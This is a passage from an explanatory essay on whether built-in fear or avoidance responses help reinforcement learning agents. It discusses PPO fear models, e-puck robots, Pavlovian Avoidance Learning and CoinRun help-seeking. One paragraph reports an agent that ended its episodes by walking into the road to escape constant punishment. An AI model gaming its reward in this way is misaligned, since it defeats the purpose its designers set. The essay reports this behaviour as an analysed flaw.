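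Sanchez and colleagues wanted the agent to learn about the road as a child might learn from a parent's warning. They made 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the road and 38 in which it moved some other way, and trained a memory network to tell them apart. While the agent learned with PPO, this network compared its latest three views with the stored examples. If the match with danger was above a threshold, the agent received a punishment. Another version judged danger from a single image. Each version had five runs of 1,000 episodes:

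| Agent | Average episode length (steps) | Average reward from the task | Highest reward from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear from single images | 61 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Fear from sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

PPO without fear never reached the goal. Sanchez and colleagues claim that their agent can solve this kind of environment, but its average reward of 0.001 hardly supports that. An earlier method averaged 0.769, but it had much more help, starting from a known optimal policy. Episode length is better evidence for fear. Because the agents almost never reached the goal, a longer episode usually means the agent stayed out of the road longer. At the two lower thresholds, fear extended the average episode by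 12% to 18%. At the highest threshold, the network punished only very close matches with the examples, and episodes were slightly shorter than without fear.

Fear from single images had the opposite of the intended effect, because that network constantly punished the agent, by about 0.5 points per step. The agent could stop the punishment by ending the episode, and the quickest way to do that was to walk into the road. The agent was responding sensibly to a badly designed reward, much as the agent on the ladder did in Montezuma's Revenge.

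In this experiment the road always ended the episode, and the researchers chose the examples knowing this. The cue was therefore reliable, but that was not enough to produce good behaviour. The punishment could keep the agent away from the road, but it did not indicate where the goal was, and Sanchez and colleagues attributed many of the failures to PPO's weak exploration. This kind of fear also lacks the main advantage of a built-in response, which works before the agent has learned anything. The agent updated its policy every 450 steps, the length of three full episodes, so the punishment had no effect on where it walked until the first update.

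## When do built-in fast responses make an agent less robust?

A built-in tendency to withdraw from danger can keep a new agent out of trouble and later keep it from its goal. The weight of the tendency makes a large difference, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. An agent has to cross a place marked by a danger cue. Crossing is worthwhile despite the danger, and the agent has already learned this, so its learned advantage for advancing is 1. The cue also triggers a built-in urge to withdraw, with a strength of 2. As in the simulated rats, the Pavlovian weight ω sets how much the urge counts against what the agent has learned:

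score(advance) = (1 − ω) × 1

score(withdraw) = ω × 2

With a softmax slope of 5, the chance of advancing is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × ((1 − ω) − 2ω)))

| ω | Chance of advancing | Chance of advancing at five such places in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | about 1 in 2 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | about 1 in 400,000 |

A modest increase in ω therefore stops a cautious agent from acting at all. More training wouldn't help, because the agent's estimate of the advantage is already correct.

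A heavy weight also makes the advantage harder to discover. Suppose the agent has not yet crossed and its learned advantage is still 0. With ω = 0.2, it advances on about 12% of its visits, so it first tries crossing after about 8 visits on average. With ω = 0.5, it advances on fewer than 1% of its visits and needs about 150 visits.

### Robots that avoid their partners

A built-in response can also do harm because it doesn't suit the task. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) describes two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots about 7 cm wide, that had 60 seconds to find a round feeding zone in an arena 1 metre square. A robot could detect the food only when it was on top of it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell which direction the signal came from. The score was the average share of the time that the two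 robots spent on the food. The zone was 20 cm across, which left room for both, but they had to stay close together on it to score well.

In the simplest design, a small neural network with a memory of earlier steps controlled each robot. The other designs placed the same kind of network inside a selection mechanism modelled on the basal ganglia, brain structures thought to choose between competing actions. At each step, this mechanism selected either the network or one of two innate behaviours: exploring with random turns, or turning away from the nearest obstacle. Montes-Gonzalez set the priorities by hand in one version and added a reflex that stopped the robot on food in another. In a third, the 17 numbers that controlled the selection evolved along with the network.

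Each design evolved for 150 generations. The champion from each run then faced 100 new episodes:

| Controller | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 |
| Innate behaviours, evolved priorities | 3 | 0.362 |
| Innate behaviours and stopping reflex, hand-set priorities | 1 | 0.336 |
| Innate behaviours, hand-set priorities | 1 | 0.257 |

In each episode, the time each robot spent on the food differed by about 13.5 seconds between the first two designs. Scores within each of these designs varied by less than 0.03 between runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck.

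The avoidance reflex responded to the partner as it would to a wall. In the version with hand-set priorities and no stopping reflex, it came on in 12% of the steps a robot spent on the food with its partner nearby, and never when the partner was far away. The two robots were on the food together only 4.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for the network alone. Avoidance came just before only 5 of 46 departures from the food, so it probably didn't cause most of them. The main problem seems to have been that the innate behaviours interrupted the network's search before the robots reached the food. These behaviours took over in about a third of all steps, nearly always away from the food.

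Every design with innate behaviours also had the selection mechanism, and Montes-Gonzalez did not test the mechanism without those behaviours. The mechanism may therefore account for some of the loss.

When the priorities could evolve, the weight that linked obstacles to avoidance fell from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. The weight that made a hungry robot explore fell from 0.6 to between −0.19 and 0.48, and obstacles suppressed the network less. Montes-Gonzalez concludes that evolution consistently shifted control to the network. The weight changes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because if all 17 numbers had drifted at random, about four would have moved in the same direction in all three runs. The scores are more convincing, because with the same two innate behaviours, the evolved priorities scored 0.362 and the hand-set ones 0.257, although the hand-set version had only one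 run.

Montes-Gonzalez also moved the champions to an arena 1.5 metres square, with episodes of 90 seconds. The designs with innate behaviours lost between 23% and 45% of their scores, while the three runs of the network alone lost 5%, 23% and 36%. These ranges overlap, although he concludes that the reflexes made the robots less robust. In the run that lost only 5%, the robots signalled when they were on the food, which helps more in a large arena. The signal may not fully explain the small loss, since one run with reflexes evolved a similar signal and still lost at least 23%. With so few runs, the lower scores of the designs with reflexes in the original arena are stronger evidence against the reflexes than the losses in the larger one.

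### A fear system with an adjustable weight

The priorities of the e-pucks could change only between generations. An agent might do better if it could reduce the weight of a built-in response during its own lifetime. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built a model that does this, called Pavlovian Avoidance Learning. It has an ordinary learner, which learns state-action values (Q) from rewards and punishments together, and a fear system, which ignores rewards and learns to predict only punishment. The predicted punishment, V_fear, makes withdrawal more likely:

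score(withdrawal action) = (1 − ω) × Q + ω × V_fear

score(any other action) = (1 − ω) × Q

The agent learns how much to fear each place, but not which actions count as withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues set those actions beforehand by training an agent in the same environment with punishments only, as a substitute for evolution.

The weight depends on how wrong the ordinary learner's recent predictions have been. With the settings from the main experiment, the agent makes these updates after each step:

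average error ← average error + 0.06 × (size of latest error − average error)

ω = 6.5 × average error, up to a maximum of 1

ω settles around 0.65 if errors average 0.1 and falls to 0.13 if they shrink to 0.02, so the agent becomes less fearful as its predictions improve. Because ω depends only on the size of the errors, an unexpected reward raises it as much as an unexpected punishment of the same size.

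In the main experiment, the agent crossed a grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1, and the agent slipped sideways on 10% of its moves. Mahajan and colleagues added up the pain and the steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the totals over ten runs.

With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent suffered less pain than an agent without a fear system but took more steps to reach the goal. With ω fixed at 0.9, it did badly on both measures, because it had trouble reaching the goal and an episode ended only when it got there. The agent with a flexible ω suffered almost as little pain as the one fixed at 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

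However, the flexible weight settled at about 0.42 instead of falling to zero, because the slips kept producing errors. The comparison used fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so it doesn't show how a fixed weight near 0.4 would have done. Some of the benefit may have come from having a moderate weight rather than from changing it.

Mahajan and colleagues found better evidence for flexibility when they moved the goal to a different corner halfway through training. The agent with ω fixed at 0.5 continued to behave rigidly, while the flexible agent found the new location efficiently. They also built a grid to represent chronic pain, in which the agent could choose to stay still. An agent with a constant level of fear often got stuck in a painful place and failed to reach the goal, like the paralysed agent in the illustration. The flexible agent overcame its fear and finished its episodes.

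Fear also affected what the agents learned. In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1, but the squares on the way to the larger reward caused at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the larger reward was only slightly better, and Mahajan and colleagues found that an agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. As they raised the fixed weight, the agent visited the squares leading to the larger reward less often, so it learned less about their value and got less of the experience that might have corrected its bias.

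The flexible weight still depends on the designer. The best fixed weight differed across three further grids, but the flexible agent also needed tuning. For each grid, Mahajan and colleagues separately chose how fast the average error changes and how strongly it affects ω. The results held for nearby values, but the researchers claim only that suitable settings exist, and a designer who doesn't know the environment may not find them.

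In a virtual-reality experiment, 28 people had to touch or withdraw from jellyfish that could shock them. A model with a flexible weight fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight, but direct measures of their bias showed no significant effect.

### Fear that a large reward can outweigh

One assumption of the model is that fear should compete with reward. In a published review of an earlier version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*, one reviewer objected that a fixed weighting of the two is not strictly safe, because the agent will take a fatal action if the promised reward is large enough. The reviewer suggested a fixed threshold instead, which would rule out some options altogether.

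In the opening illustration, with ω = 0.5, the agent advances only 8% of the time when its learned advantage is 1, but 99% of the time when a larger promised reward raises the advantage to 4. The same weight can therefore keep the agent from taking a small, worthwhile risk but still let it take a fatal one.

Mahajan and colleagues replied that the fear system protects the agent up to a point, because it stores punishments separately and later rewards can't overwrite its memory of harm. This answers only part of the objection. A large reward could still outweigh the memory without erasing it, and the memory can also fade, since V_fear falls when the agent returns to a place and nothing bad happens.

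The reviewer also argued that an ordinary learner would probably behave the same way if punishments counted for more. Mahajan and colleagues accepted that this was possible and agreed to soften their claims that a separate fear system was needed. They did not run the comparison, so the experiments show that this kind of fear can reduce harm, but not that it does so better than a larger penalty would.

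Two of the researchers, Mahajan and Seymour, later described the fear system as a soft constraint in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026). They suggest that reward can make up for some harms, but that others, such as severe tissue damage, are better treated as limits that no reward can override. A hard limit would meet the reviewer's objection, but it requires the designer to be right about what is dangerous. If the designer wrongly treats a harmless place as dangerous, the agent will keep avoiding it no matter how much experience it gains.

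### Strong and weak bias

Machine learning has a more general account of this trade-off. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney uses "bias" to mean everything apart from the data that affects what a learner concludes. A bias can be correct or incorrect, and strong or weak. One measure of its strength is how much evidence the learner needs to overcome it. A strong bias speeds up learning if it is correct, but an incorrect bias is better weak, because the learner can then correct it with less data. No single bias works well in every environment.

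In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney compares instinct to a strong bias and learning to a weak one. Instinct can spare an animal a dangerous period of trial and error, but it tends to be brittle when the environment changes.

In the opening illustration, the strength of the bias determines how many crossings the agent needs to overcome it. The agent prefers to advance once its learned advantage is greater than 2ω / (1 − ω). Suppose its estimate starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the true value of 1 each time it crosses. With ω = 0.2, the estimate has to exceed 0.5, which takes seven crossings. With ω = 0.5, it would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because it never rises above 1. A fixed weight can therefore make a bias impossible to correct, even if the agent learns the true value of crossing.

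Whether a built-in response helps or harms seems to depend mainly on three conditions. First, the response has to suit the task. The e-pucks' sensors correctly detected something nearby, but turning away was a mistake because the robots had to share the food. In the easier version of the winter clearing, the warnings of wind were accurate, but taking shelter was no longer worth the time.

The second condition is that the cue must remain reliable enough, and the reliability required depends on the stakes. Suppose crossing a marked place gains 1 point if it is safe and loses 9 if it is dangerous, while withdrawing gains nothing. Withdrawing is then better if marked places are dangerous more than 10% of the time. If the loss is only 1 point, they have to be dangerous more than half the time. A cue that usually gives false alarms can therefore justify withdrawal when the possible harm is serious.

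If the cue falls below this level and the agent keeps withdrawing, it may never find out that the place has become safe, because it no longer goes there. Mahajan and Seymour likewise warn that inherited expectations can protect an agent early on but do harm if they spread to the wrong situations or don't change when the environment becomes safer.

Most of the evidence that built-in responses help comes from experiments in which the cues were correct. This includes the evidence for Pavlovian Avoidance Learning, whose withdrawal actions came from training in the same grid. Another reviewer of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making* called this training unrealistic, because an agent would have to meet a lot of danger during it to learn how to avoid danger later. Mahajan and colleagues answered that animals would have acquired this knowledge through evolution. A robot's designer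 would need a good simulation or some other source of the same knowledge.

The third condition is that the agent can learn to give the response less weight if it turns out to be wrong. The flexible agent could do this when the goal moved. The agent with a fixed weight could learn new values but could not reduce the influence of fear on its choices.

Turney recommends the opposite order, starting with a weak bias and gradually strengthening it. He bases this on the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a new behaviour to evolve and instinct later replaces the learning. In one simulation he describes, each individual had 20 genetic settings, some fixed and some left open to trial and error. The share left open rose at first and then fell over several hundred generations, as correct fixed settings replaced open ones.

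The two recommendations address different kinds of ignorance. In Turney's case, nobody knows the correct bias at the start, so it makes sense to keep the bias weak until the search finds a good one. In Pavlovian Avoidance Learning, the correct withdrawal actions are available from the start, but the individual agent knows too little. An evolved instinct could follow both patterns by growing stronger over generations while losing influence during each individual's life. But if the designer doesn't know whether the response is correct, giving it a high weight at the start is risky.

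### When the agent is confidently wrong

An agent should become less fearful as its uncertainty falls only if low uncertainty means it is safe. In Pavlovian Avoidance Learning, uncertainty is an average of past errors, so a danger the agent has never encountered does not raise it.

Suppose a well-trained agent has an average error of 0.01, which gives an ω of about 0.07. It then runs into a new hazard, which produces an error of 1. With the settings from the main experiment, ω jumps to about 0.45. In the opening illustration, this would cut the chance of advancing from 98% to 15%. The agent becomes cautious after a single accident, but that is too late if the accident destroys it.

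The same problem exists at the beginning of training. Mahajan and colleagues started the average error at 0 because they saw no principled way to choose another value. The weight of fear, ω, therefore also starts at 0, when the agent has learned least. If the agent's errors averaged 0.1, ω would reach about 0.3 after ten updates.

The measure can also fail in the other direction, because an unpredictable but harmless environment keeps producing errors, so ω stays high. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

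These experiments don't directly test a confident agent that meets a new danger, because the painful squares stayed where they were when the researchers moved the goal. The closest evidence comes from the CoinRun agents that could ask for help. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end could ask a second agent, trained with coins in random places, what to do next. Under one set of rules, the first agent asked when it was unsure which action to take, for example when even its most likely action had a low probability.

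The agent rarely asked for help when it reached a coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the far wall, after passing the coin. It was confident while making the mistake and became uncertain only when the level didn't end as expected. Asking for the same amount of help at random moments worked significantly better. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought help earlier in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

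This evidence is indirect, because the agent was asking for help rather than withdrawing from danger, and the rules measured uncertainty about actions rather than past prediction errors. But prediction errors would probably have come just as late, because the critic in CoinRun predicted a reward near the end wall, and the large error would come when the agent got there and found no coin.

Mahajan and Seymour expect it to be useful to compare how reliable competing systems have been and give control to the most reliable one. This could help when one system has started to make more errors than another. It wouldn't help with a danger that none of them has encountered, because it also relies on past errors.

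An earlier warning would have to come from something other than the agent's own confidence. In CoinRun, the picture on the screen contained enough information to give one. Trinh and colleagues trained a separate program to decide from the picture when the agent should get help, and it called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. A similar program trained on the agent's internal state called for help less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), apparently because it had learned to respond to ledges. But both programs were trained on levels with the coin in random places, and a designer who had such levels in advance could have used them to train the agent itself.
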